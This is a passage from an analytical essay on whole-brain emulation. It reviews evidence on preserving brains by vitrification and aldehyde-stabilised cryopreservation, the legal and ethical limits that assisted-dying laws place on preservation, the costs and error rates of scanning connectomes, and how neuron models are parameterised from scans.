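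Technicians can avoid forming ice by vitrifying the brain. They replace much of its water with cryoprotectants, chemicals that stop ice crystals from forming, and cool it below about −130 °C, where it solidifies as a glass. The main difficulty is the blood-brain barrier, the lining that controls what passes from the blood into the brain. Water leaves through it faster than cryoprotectants can enter, so the brain shrinks. According to *Honey I shrunk the brain*, a brain can lose half its weight or more with a solution called M22, and practitioners currently take this as a sign that the perfusion (pumping the solution through the blood vessels) went well.

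That essay examines a 2026 study by Gregory Fahy and colleagues at 21st Century Medicine, a cryobiology company. They vitrified rabbit brains, rewarmed them and looked for damage. They could see synapses in the shrunken tissue, but it was too compressed to follow individual nerve fibres. Washing out some of the M22 before fixing the tissue gave clearer images, but washing out more of it burst some neurons. Fahy's group reports that it can now prevent the bursting, but has not yet published the data.

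The same study included cortex samples from a 73-year-old man with terminal cancer. His brain had been short of oxygen for two days before he died. It was cooled, but went three hours without blood before perfusion began. After four years in liquid nitrogen, the samples showed no obvious ice damage. Light microscopy showed that the cells regained their general shapes after partial rehydration, but it cannot show whether the connections between them were intact.

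Vitrification's one advantage over fixation is that the tissue might work again. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, cooled slices of mouse hippocampus to −196 °C and stored them for up to a week. After rewarming, the neurons fired, their synapses transmitted signals, and strong stimulation still produced long-term potentiation. In one pathway, the potentiation was somewhat weaker than in untreated slices. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only seven or eight slices per group, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

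The researchers also vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull and kept them at −140 °C for up to eight days. About one attempt in three gave usable tissue, and synapses in that tissue could also strengthen. The successful brains had shrunk to roughly 70 percent of normal mass. When an earlier version of the procedure shrank brains to below 45 percent, the researchers got no synaptic response. This is a concern for human cryonics, where practitioners treat severe shrinkage as a good sign.

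These results do not show that any memory survived. Long-term potentiation shows that a synapse can still change, as new learning requires, but the experimenters did not test whether the mice's brains still held anything learned earlier. The slices also last only 10 to 15 hours after rewarming, and a human brain is far too large to cool and rewarm as quickly as a mouse's with the same equipment. The closest thing to a test of memory is work cited by McKenzie and colleagues in which *C. elegans* worms kept correlates of long-term memory through cryopreservation, but a worm's nervous system is far simpler than a human's.

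### Combining the two, and the prizes

Fixation works fast but leaves some molecules free to drift over the years, while vitrification prevents drift but shrinks the brain. In 2015, McIntyre and Fahy, then both at 21st Century Medicine, published a method that combines them, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation:

1. Pump glutaraldehyde through the brain's blood vessels, with a detergent that makes the blood-brain barrier more permeable.
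2. Slowly add a cryoprotectant, ethylene glycol, until it reaches a high concentration (65 percent in the rabbits).
3. Cool the brain to about −135 °C, where it turns to glass.

Fixation stops decay, so researchers can add the cryoprotectant slowly enough to avoid severe shrinkage. Fixation probably also strengthens the membranes and blood vessels. The method worked on rabbits and then on pigs. After vitrifying and rewarming samples, the researchers could follow nerve fibres and see synapses clearly.

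McIntyre was competing for a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who makes three-dimensional maps of brain tissue, had started the foundation in 2010 because cryonics organisations were publishing only single images of badly shrunken tissue. To win, an entrant had to preserve a whole mammal brain so that each synapse could be traced back to the neurons it joined. The brain also had to be likely to last at least 100 years in storage.

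Nectome, a company that McIntyre later co-founded, describes the judging in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026). Hayworth watched for three days while McIntyre preserved, vitrified and rewarmed a rabbit and a pig. Hayworth put tamper-proof seals on the samples whenever they were out of his sight. He then imaged pieces from randomly chosen regions in three dimensions, at a resolution of 8 or 16 nanometres (a synapse is typically about 100 nanometres wide). He and Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist at Princeton, traced neurons through the images. The foundation awarded the prize for small mammals in 2016 and the one for large mammals in 2018.

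This is good evidence that the method can preserve the wiring of a large brain. The judges could examine only samples, but a method that ruined much of the brain would probably have left damage in some of them. They did not test for memories or check directly whether particular molecules were still in place. The conditions were also ideal, since the method requires the fixative to go in before death. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* confirms that the rabbit was alive when perfusion began.

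### The first minutes after death

When blood flow stops, neurons run out of the energy they need to pump ions across their membranes. The differences in ion concentration collapse, the transmitter glutamate builds up to toxic levels, and enzymes begin to break the cells down. But many cells do not disintegrate for hours. Scientific American's *Brain Restoration System Explores Hazy Territory between Being Dead or Alive* describes an experiment that restored some cellular functions in pigs' brains hours after death. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that the brain's connections and their molecules decompose over hours to days, and more slowly if the brain is cold.

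The deadline for perfusion is much earlier, because the blood vessels soon stop letting fluid through, after which fixative cannot reach parts of the brain where the synapses may still be in fairly good condition. From experiments on pigs, Nectome's researchers estimate that they must start washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*. The company works to a limit of 12 minutes.

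To meet this limit, Nectome adapted the 2015 method to start after death. It gives a blood thinner beforehand and has completed the surgery on a pig in four and a half minutes. Three-dimensional images of the preserved pig brains appear traceable, while brains left only a few minutes longer had large pale areas that the fluid had not reached properly.

The company also invited an outsider, Andrew Critch, a co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to watch it preserve a rat. The team waited five minutes after the rat's heart stopped before starting. It later kept half the brain at −32 °C and the other half at 60 °C for twelve hours to speed up any decay. Critch chose slices at random, took them to a microscopy laboratory at Berkeley, and concluded after consulting neuroscientists that both halves were traceable and of nearly the same quality. This suggests that a well-fixed brain is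 very stable and storage may not require the extreme cold of the original method.

Human brains have so far been preserved less well. Nectome pumped preservative fluid through the brain of a 46-year-old man with ALS about 90 minutes after he died with medical assistance. The company considers it the best-preserved whole human brain in the world. But some regions received no fluid, and Hayworth judged that the connections between neurons could not be traced even in a region that did.

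*Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer delay. A woman in her early fifties with ALS had asked doctors at a German university hospital to preserve her brain. She died by assisted suicide at home, and the doctors could not remove her brain until 20 hours later. They soaked it in fixative for two weeks and took a tiny sample from the back. Some synapses were still recognisable, but holes had formed throughout the surrounding tissue. Her brain is due to go into permanent storage at −150 °C. The doctors received two other patients' brains more than 24 hours after death, and both had decay visible to the naked eye.

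Damage of this kind does not necessarily destroy information. McKenzie and colleagues argue that when a hole squeezes a nerve fibre out of sight, or a synapse's vesicles break up, the molecules often stay nearby, and a future method might infer where everything used to be. This is possible, but each inferred structure adds uncertainty to an emulation that already depends on small differences between synapses. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue* that imperfect preservation, which is common in brain banks, already makes electron microscope images hard to interpret.

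### Why the law matters

A limit of twelve minutes practically requires a planned death. In 2018, Nectome planned to avoid any delay by starting before death. Fortune (2018) reported that it would put terminally ill customers on life support, anaesthetise them and pump the chemicals into their carotid arteries. The founders called the procedure "100% fatal", and one critic called the prospect of revival an "abjectly false hope". MIT's Media Lab ended a contract with the company after the publicity, according to *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018).

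Even in US states where assisted dying is legal, a terminally ill patient must swallow the prescribed drugs, and the preservation team can begin only after someone has declared the patient dead. Nectome's current plan relies on Oregon's Death With Dignity Act. Ethicists warn that combining assisted dying with a commercial service could strain the law's purpose and raise problems of consent, according to Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig to People* (2026).

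Delays are longer in Germany because the law treats assisted suicide as a non-natural death, so the police and a public prosecutor must release the body before anyone can touch the brain. German, Grotemeyer and colleagues propose a dedicated hospital unit where death, legal checks and preservation could follow one another quickly, which would require new legislation. They also warn that some patients might end their lives too early to get a better-preserved brain, and recommend independent review of each decision.

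These limits greatly reduce the number of people anyone could copy. Preservation would almost certainly come too late for a surgeon who dies suddenly of a heart attack. A surgeon with advanced dementia might be unable to give valid consent, and the disease would already have destroyed some of what a copy is supposed to contain. The best candidates are mentally competent people with a terminal illness who live where assisted dying is legal and choose to die at a set time with a surgical team nearby.

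### What survives each method

Neuroscientists do not agree on which physical features hold memories, so a good method should preserve as many of the candidates as possible. The table combines the experimental results above with estimates by McKenzie and colleagues, which assume that preservation starts immediately after death.

| Possible carrier | Fixation and liquid storage | Vitrification alone | Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation |
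|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring and synapse shape | Largely intact, with some changes over decades | Possibly intact, but shrinkage has prevented tracing in whole brains | Traceable in samples from whole rabbit and pig brains |
| Protein positions | Mostly kept, with some chemical change | Mostly kept | Kept, though a protein's folded shape may change |
| RNA and DNA | Mostly kept, with possible damage over time | Mostly kept | Mostly kept, but bound in place and hard to sequence |
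| Lipids | Mostly kept, with some loss | Mostly kept | Mostly kept |
| Ion concentrations | Lost | Disturbed, though living cells can restore them after rewarming | Lost |

The loss of ion concentrations probably matters least. These concentrations also collapse when blood flow to the brain is briefly interrupted, and long-term memories can survive that. An emulation could start with typical concentrations if the scan showed which channels and pumps each cell had.

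RNA would be a bigger problem if the molecular theories of memory were right. A fixed brain still contains its RNA, but if a memory were stored in RNA sequences, someone would have to read them without extracting the RNA from the gel. If most neuroscientists are right that memories lie mainly in connections and their strengths, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation keeps the most important features. It also fixes dendritic spines before the brain gets very cold, which should prevent the temporary spine loss that cooling can cause in living tissue.

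### Structure, memory and the person

Advocates of preservation sometimes conflate the claims that a method preserves the brain's structure, that the preserved structure still contains the person's memories, and that someone could eventually restore the person. The evidence for preserved structure is strong in pigs and rabbits, but nobody has yet shown a whole human brain preserved well enough to trace its connections. Restoring a person would require reading the memories and building a working emulation. It also depends on whether a copy would be the same person, which imaging cannot determine.

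The claim that fixation preserves memory rests on indirect arguments. McKenzie and colleagues point out that people can recall a distant memory in under a second, using brain regions centimetres apart. Only electrical signals travelling through the brain's connections seem fast enough for this. If so, whatever shapes those signals must hold the memory, mainly the wiring and the molecules attached to it, which fixation mostly preserves. Fixed tissue also shows some traces of learning, such as the enlarged terminals and spines that Uytiepo and colleagues found in mice after fear conditioning.

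But those traces did not reveal what the mice had learned, and nobody has yet recovered a specific memory from a fixed brain. Middlebrooks (2025) brought five experts together to discuss the problem in *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, and decoding a nontrivial memory was still a future goal. Doctors are more sceptical than neuroscientists. German, Grotemeyer and colleagues cite a survey in which US physicians gave a median estimate of a 25.5 percent chance that preservation under ideal conditions could keep enough information for future recovery.

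Hayworth thinks preserving structure to the prize's standard is overwhelmingly likely to capture what a future restoration would need. McKenzie and colleagues are more cautious, but argue that dying people should not have to wait for proof. They call today's methods "experimental" preservation, as distinct from "verifiable" preservation, which nobody can yet offer. Their argument is reasonable for someone who is about to die anyway, because burial or cremation certainly destroys the information. It is weaker if the person would die earlier to be preserved, or would spend money that the family needs.

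It is also weaker as a reason to think that individual emulation is practical. A dying person may sensibly accept a modest chance of success, but an engineer planning to copy a surgeon's skills needs a method that reliably preserves them. Researchers could test preservation directly by training animals on different tasks, preserving their brains, and having colleagues who don't know which animal learned which task try to identify it from the scans. Success would show that at least one kind of memory survives, but failure would be harder to interpret because the researchers might not know how to read a memory that is still in the tissue.

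## Scanning a whole human brain

If a surgical team preserved someone's brain so well that every connection could still be traced, the brain would then have to be scanned. Mapping the wiring is mostly an engineering problem, because neuroscientists already know how to map a small piece of brain. They have mapped whole fly brains and about a millionth of a human brain. Copying a person would mean mapping the entire human brain with few mistakes.

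### From tissue to wiring diagram

Technicians first stain the tissue with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes stand out, and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs each slice. Software then aligns the photographs into a three-dimensional stack and traces the outline of every neuron from slice to slice. People check and correct the software's work by hand, a step called proofreading. One cubic millimetre of mouse brain yielded about 28,000 slices, according to Princeton University (2025).

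Some microscopes instead photograph the surface of a solid block, shave off a thin layer with a diamond knife or an ion beam, and photograph the new surface. An ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time, but it is slow. The fastest machines split their electron beam into up to 91 smaller beams that scan side by side.

A whole human brain is too big for any of these machines. It is about 167 millimetres long, so technicians would have to cut it into slabs, perhaps a millimetre thick, and then slice each slab. Zanichelli and colleagues note that smooth cuts get harder as brains get bigger. Software would also have to match every nerve fibre that crosses a cut with its continuation on the other side, and the longest fibres would cross dozens of cuts.

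The software makes two kinds of mistake. It splits one neuron into several pieces, or it merges two neurons into one. Proofreaders scroll through the images to find both. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches.

### How fine the images must be

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres wide. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate points less than about 250 nanometres apart, so five thin axons side by side would blur into one. Researchers therefore want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side, and sometimes smaller. With 20-nanometre voxels, the thinnest axons are only two or three voxels wide, and software tracing one can easily jump to its neighbour. Finer images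 would help, but halving the side of a voxel multiplies the number of voxels by eight.

Even at a resolution of 20 nanometres, a scan of an average human brain would contain $1.5\times10^{20}$ voxels. Zanichelli and colleagues compare this with mapping the Earth. A photograph of the planet's whole surface would have about as many pixels if each covered a 2-millimetre square.

Even at high resolution, electron microscope images are grey pictures of membranes and dense clumps of protein. They show a synapse's location and size, but very little about its transmitter, its receptors or the neuron's ion channels. They also tend to miss gap junctions, where two neurons touch and pass current directly. A slim majority of surveyed neuroscientists thought a read-out would need to capture some individual biomolecules. If they are right, even a flawless electron microscope scan would leave out something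 a copy needs.

### What researchers have mapped so far

The only complete maps of adult brains come from very small animals. It took nearly 40 years to get from the first worm connectome to a whole adult fly brain. Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly's brain* reported the fly map, which was of a female, in 2024. Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind it, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) added a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the male map the largest brain map to date. Another adult fly map joining brain and nerve cord came out in June 2026, according to Scientific Frontline's *Complete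 Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026).

For mammals, researchers have only samples:

| Sample | Neurons | Connections found | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female fly, brain | About 140,000 | 54.5 million | Complete |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | Many millions | Complete |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | About 120,000 | 523 million | About 1,700 axons by January 2025 |
| Human, 1.05 mm³ of temporal cortex | About 16,000 cells | 150 million | 104 cells at first release |

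The mouse sample has fewer neurons than the male fly, but mouse neurons make far more connections. People have corrected only a small fraction of the mouse neurons. The human tissue came from epilepsy surgery. Expert reviewers spent over three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected.

Zanichelli and colleagues give the human sample's share of the brain as 0.00007 percent in one place and 0.000001 percent in another. An average brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the share is

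$$\frac{1.05}{1{,}200{,}000}\approx 8.8\times10^{-7}\approx 0.00009\%$$

The first figure is therefore about right, but the second is nearly 90 times too small. Someone may have added a percent sign to the fraction, roughly one millionth, without multiplying it by 100.

The next goal is to map about 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2 to 3 percent of the whole. One project covers the hippocampus, and another, led by the Allen Institute, samples a loop that connects the cortex with deeper regions. Changes in US government funding seem to have hurt the hippocampus project in early 2025, though its technical work continued. In September 2026, Google Research still described its mouse mapping as ongoing. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes mapping a whole mouse brain, about 500 times the size of the finished sample, as many years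 away.

### Why the estimate for a mouse fell

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. As Schons reports, twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops cheaper mapping methods, adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons by software. It attributes more than 95 percent of the total to proofreading, though its own breakdown gives a share of about 86 to 95 percent. Either way, most of the expense is human labour.

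Schons now thinks a mouse could take about five years and $100 million. He bases this on three developments.

PATHFINDER is a tracing tool that Google Research released in 2025. Earlier software relied mostly on local detail to determine whether two fragments belonged to the same neuron. PATHFINDER also uses a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. The network scores whether each proposed join would have the branching, curvature and proportions of a real neuron, and the system rejects implausible joins. Schons credits PATHFINDER with cutting human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

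That factor would reduce the Wellcome figures for proofreading to between $90 million and $260 million. Another calculation gives a similar answer. Schons puts PATHFINDER's speed at 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If these are hours of human work, as the comparison with ordinary proofreading suggests, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 7.4 million hours, or $220 million at $30 an hour. PATHFINDER alone would therefore remove most of the proofreading cost, but the remainder would probably still use up the whole $100 million, leaving nothing for microscopes.

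Expansion microscopy could make the imaging cheaper. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly. Once the tissue is 16 or 20 times its original width, an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses. Fluorescent labels also work in expanded tissue, so researchers can see some of the molecules that electron microscopes miss. Using a method called LICONN, a team imaged mouse cortex in enough detail to trace its neurons, labelled excitatory and inhibitory synapses separately, and made gap junctions visible.

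LICONN took six and a half hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, imaging a mouse brain would take one microscope about 370 years, or 75 microscopes five years, not counting the time to prepare the tissue. This is less daunting than it sounds, because the LICONN team used a standard microscope that costs far less than a multi-beam electron microscope, and faster designs exist. One imaged whole mouse brains in a day per colour, but at a resolution much too coarse for tracing every axon.

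The third development is E11 Bio's protein barcodes, part of a system called PRISM. Viruses carry the genes for 18 marker proteins into living neurons, and each neuron makes a random selection of them. Since each protein is either present or absent, there are $2^{18}=262{,}144$ possible combinations. After the animal dies, researchers expand the tissue and stain for the proteins a few at a time. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if they are hundreds of micrometres apart. In tests, the barcodes improved automatic tracing eightfold over single-colour staining. The demonstration in E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* covers a sparse set of neurons in a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus.

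Barcodes are much less useful for copying a person than for mapping a mouse. A neuron has to make the marker proteins while it is alive, so nobody can add them to a brain already in storage. The person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before dying, but Zanichelli and colleagues say the best viruses delivered through the bloodstream reach only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. A human brain would also need more combinations of markers. With 25 markers, they estimate, about 10 million of 80 billion neurons, or one in 8,000, would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to. With 18 markers, and assuming 5,000 partners per neuron, the share would be about one in 50.

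The $100 million figure is therefore a forecast that depends on several methods working together at a scale nobody has tried. Later in the same essay, Schons more cautiously estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions. Even the higher estimate is a large drop from $7 billion or more, mostly because of software, which is improving quickly.

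### From a mouse to a human

A simple way to estimate the cost of a human map is to multiply the cost per neuron by 86 billion. The answer depends enormously on which cost one uses:

| Cost per neuron | Basis | Cost for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Proofreading alone for rodent neurons, before the newest tools | $86 trillion |
| $100 | The whole process in recent maps of small animals | $8.6 trillion |
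| $1.43 | The hoped-for $100 million for a mouse's 70 million neurons | $123 billion |
| $0.01 | Schons's target for an affordable human map | $0.9 billion |

Neurons differ too much for any of these figures to be precise. About three quarters of a mouse's neurons and four fifths of a person's are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and most of those are tiny and quick to trace. This may be why the Wellcome estimate for proofreading works out to only $100 to $300 per mouse neuron, while Schons quotes $1,000.

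Imaging costs depend more on volume than on neuron count. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but 2,400 times the volume, because its neurons are more spread out. Scaling the $100 million by volume gives $240 billion, twice the figure in the table. Schons's own rough estimate is $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that, once someone has paid for the microscopes.

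Scanning time is just as much of a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty 91-beam electron microscopes would need about four years for a mouse at 10 nanometres, if each recorded 200 million voxels a second around the clock. Other estimates sound much worse. UIC's *Super-fast microscopes may help researchers map entire mouse brain* mentions up to 60 years, and Zimmer (2025) wrote in The New York Times of decades or centuries. They need not conflict, since twenty microscopes working for four years do as much as one working for eighty. An average human brain has $1.2\times10^{21}$ voxels at the same resolution, so the scan would take

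$$\frac{1.2\times10^{21}}{2\times10^{8}\ \text{per second}}=6\times10^{12}\ \text{seconds}\approx 190{,}000\ \text{microscope-years}$$

Finishing in ten years would take 19,000 such microscopes. Advanced instruments cost between $500,000 and $10 million each, so the machines alone would cost about $10 billion to $190 billion. Only a few places now have even several.

X-rays could be faster because they penetrate thick tissue. A collaboration of about ten synchrotrons (large X-ray sources) in the Asia-Pacific region plans to image an entire human brain and can already scan a cubic millimetre a minute. A single beamline at that speed would finish a brain in a little over two years. The voxels will be 300 nanometres wide, which is small enough to locate cells and large fibre bundles but too large to show synapses. Researchers have resolved single synapses with X-rays only in small samples.

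Images of a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, assuming a volume of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres, 10-nanometre voxels and two bytes per voxel. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so storing them would take at least 100 million 20-terabyte hard drives. A mouse brain would need about one exabyte, a thousandth of a zettabyte. The Wellcome estimate for a mouse brain was 500 petabytes, half as much, which matches one byte per voxel.

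Storage is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. Compression can already shrink electron microscope data by a factor of 128 without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce a human brain to about 16 to 22 exabytes. Software could also trace each region as the images arrive and keep only the finished map, which would be far smaller. But if the goal is to copy a person, deleting the images is risky while nobody knows which details hold memories. Compression that preserves the outlines of neurons might still lose the vesicles or the exact size of a spine.

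Better AI could nearly eliminate proofreading, and Schons says many experts expect this soon. He is more sceptical about how much it would help with the other steps, because chemistry and physics limit how fast technicians can cut, stain and image tissue, and one failed step can delay the whole sequence.

### How many mistakes a copy could tolerate

A long axon gives tracing software many chances to go wrong. At 20 nanometres per image, an axon 1 millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. If the chance of a mistake at each image is $p$, the chance of following the axon through $n$ images without one is

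$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

With one mistake per million images, the software would follow 95 percent of 1-millimetre axons correctly. Some human axons run for 10 centimetres or more, through 5 million images, and it would follow fewer than 1 percent of those correctly. To get 99 percent of them right, it could make only about two mistakes per billion images. These figures are only a rough guide, because real mistakes cluster in difficult places and checks on a neuron's overall shape can repair many of them.

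The damage from a mistake also varies. A split near the tip of an axon loses a few synapses, but one near the cell body can cut off thousands. A merge can give a neuron thousands of connections it never had. If proofreading left 99.9 percent of neurons free of serious errors, which would be an excellent result, a map of a human brain would still contain 86 million badly wired neurons.

Nobody knows whether a copy would work with that many tracing errors. It might, because memories seem to survive the brain's own turnover of spines and its loss of some cells. If a copy were missing a random 1 percent of its synapses, the person's friends might not notice. But tracing errors are concentrated in long, thin axons, so they could weaken one kind of connection throughout the brain. If most of them were in the fibres between the hippocampus and the cortex, for example, the copy might lose access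 to memories whose traces were otherwise intact. False connections from merges could be worse still, since an ordinary ageing brain does not suddenly gain thousands of connections to the wrong region.

Measuring synapse strength is another source of error. Bartol and colleagues estimate that neighbouring sizes of spine head in the hippocampus differ by only about 17 percent in volume. For a spine head 400 nanometres across, that is a difference of about 20 nanometres in width, or one or two voxels. The resolution used for tracing is therefore just about fine enough to record these strengths, with little room for blur or uneven swelling of the tissue.

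Researchers could measure how many tracing mistakes a brain model can tolerate by studying a small animal that had learned something. They would add mistakes on purpose to a working model of its brain and see when the learned behaviour disappeared. This requires a model that retains what the animal learned, which nobody has yet built from a scan.

### One complete brain or samples from many

A generic brain-based system avoids most of these demands. Its designers want to know which kinds of neurons exist, which kinds connect to each other and how strongly, and they can learn much of this from small samples. Recording a random 1 percent of a sample's connections incorrectly barely changes an estimate of how often one type of neuron connects to another. If a slice tears, the researchers can replace it with a sample from someone else, which they can't do when copying a particular person's brain.

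Neuroscientists have pooled data in this way from the start. The first worm connectome combined images from several animals. *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成*, a Chinese news report (刘, 2026), describes a more recent example. Researchers in Switzerland and at the Allen Institute analysed 547 experiments that traced where signals from the mouse motor cortex go. They found 16 subregions, each with its own pattern of connections, and two other methods gave the same result. The map doesn't show individual synapses and would be no use for copying a particular mouse's brain, but it offers general knowledge that a designer of brain-based AI could use.

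A small sample can also reveal general rules. In the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, researchers found types of inhibitory neuron that connect only to certain other types. Mariela Petkova, a biophysicist at Harvard who did not work on the project, told Zimmer that the brain is "a lot less messy than people thought." Bock has decided against mapping another giant connectome and is setting up a $19 million service for smaller, comparative projects. Such projects suit the generic route.

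But pooling has limits. Most long axons quickly leave a cubic millimetre of cortex, so small samples reveal little about how distant regions connect. Tracing experiments in animals and coarse scans of whole human brains can fill some of this gap. Data from other species can also mislead. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a study in which neurons in macaque cortex received two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than in mice. So although the Harvard neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman calls a mouse brain "a miniature version of a human brain" in Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*, a designer who simply enlarged a mouse's cortex could get the wiring badly wrong. Learning also shapes adult tissue, so its average wiring may differ from a newborn's.

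The Allen Institute wrote in May 2026 that a human brain emulation was probably a few decades away. Even people who want to emulate brains expect to pool their data at first. Schons expects the earliest emulations to be generic because researchers will have to combine measurements from many individuals to get enough data. Researchers can then use this general knowledge in any number of systems, but copying each new person would require another complete scan, which Schons estimates would cost tens of billions of dollars.

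## From a scan to a running model that remembers

To run a finished connectome, someone has to write an equation for how each neuron responds to its inputs and then set the equation's parameters. Emulation appeals partly because this seems to require understanding only the brain's components, not the mind they produce. Sandberg has called this assumption "nonorganicism". The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More* (2022), replies that it depends on which properties of the components matter. Copying a brain is an enormous but well-defined engineering job if the wiring is enough, but how to proceed is much less clear if neurochemical details matter too.

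### The equation for one neuron

Most whole-brain models use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Inputs push its voltage up or down, and the voltage drifts back towards a resting level. If it reaches a threshold first, the neuron fires and resets. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this equation for every neuron in a fly's brain. Neuron $i$ has a voltage $v_i$ and a synaptic input $g_i$ that fades with time:

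$$\tau_m\frac{dv_i}{dt}=-(v_i-V_{\text{rest}})+g_i,\qquad \tau_s\frac{dg_i}{dt}=-g_i$$

When neuron $j$ fires, the input to neuron $i$ jumps after a short delay by

$$\Delta g_i=s_j\,n_{ij}\,W$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, $s_j$ is $+1$ if neuron $j$ excites its targets and $-1$ if it inhibits them, and $W$ is the effect of one synapse.

| Term | Value in the fly model | Where it came from |
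|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses, $n_{ij}$ | Different for each pair | Counted in the scan |
| Sign, $s_j$ | $+1$ or $-1$ | Software's guess at the transmitter, from the images |
| Effect of one synapse, $W$ | 0.275 mV | Tuned by the modellers |
| Resting level and threshold | −52 mV and −45 mV | Earlier fly studies, same for every neuron |
| Time constants, $\tau_m$ and $\tau_s$ | 20 ms and 5 ms | Earlier fly studies, same for every neuron |
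| Delay, and pause after firing | 1.8 ms and 2.2 ms | Earlier fly studies, same for every neuron |

Only the first row comes straight from the scan, but the other values also affect when a neuron fires. Solving the equations with these values shows that a spike at one synapse raises the voltage by at most 0.04 mV, so about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire. If $W$ were 30 percent larger, about 124 would be enough. Shiu and colleagues chose $W$ so that a simulated taste of sugar would activate a feeding muscle's motor neuron, and their results held when they changed it by 30 percent.

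The guessed signs can be wrong. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software had labelled a pair of widely connected neurons as excitatory when they are inhibitory in real flies. The equation also leaves out gap junctions and the slower chemical signals that drift between cells. It gives neurons no background activity, so the whole brain is silent until it is stimulated. The equation also keeps $n_{ij}$ and $W$ fixed, so a model that uses it unmodified cannot learn.

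### From the size of a synapse to its strength

Multiplying the number of synapses by a constant treats all synapses as equally strong. This may be a tolerable approximation in flies, although *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* warns that two connections with the same count could still differ in strength. It works badly in mammals. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* cites recordings from pairs of connected neurons in rat cortex, where response size varied 20-fold and was only weakly related to the number of synapses. The experimenters attributed most of the variation to differences in how reliably each synapse released its transmitter.

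The size of a synapse is a better guide to its strength. Holler and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, recorded from connected pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then used an electron microscope to find the synapses between the same two cells. Strength increased in proportion to size. This is the best evidence so far that a scan can supply the synaptic strengths a copy needs.

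But it covers one kind of connection, between excitatory neurons in one area of the mouse brain. Synapses with other receptors would need their own calibration, and so would the properties of the neurons themselves, such as their thresholds. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem. It is less daunting than scanning in one respect, because if researchers learned to read a certain type of human synapse, they could use the result for everyone they scanned afterwards.

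### The same wiring can behave in different ways

Without such calibrations, modellers can adjust the unknown numbers until the model's activity matches recordings from a living brain. This is called parameter fitting, but a good match does not guarantee that the numbers are right. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a rhythm that a few neurons produce in the stomach of crabs and lobsters. They ran more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model with different synapse strengths and neuron properties, and very different versions produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms. A later model of the same circuit, in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic*, has nine currents in each of its three neurons and seven synapses between them, so modellers must set 34 strengths.

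Someone copying a brain might not need to find the exact original values if many others work as well. But two versions that behave alike in one situation can behave differently in another. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how injecting current into such a circuit can reveal differences that don't show in its normal rhythm. Likewise, a copy fitted only to a person's ordinary brain activity might go wrong in an emergency.

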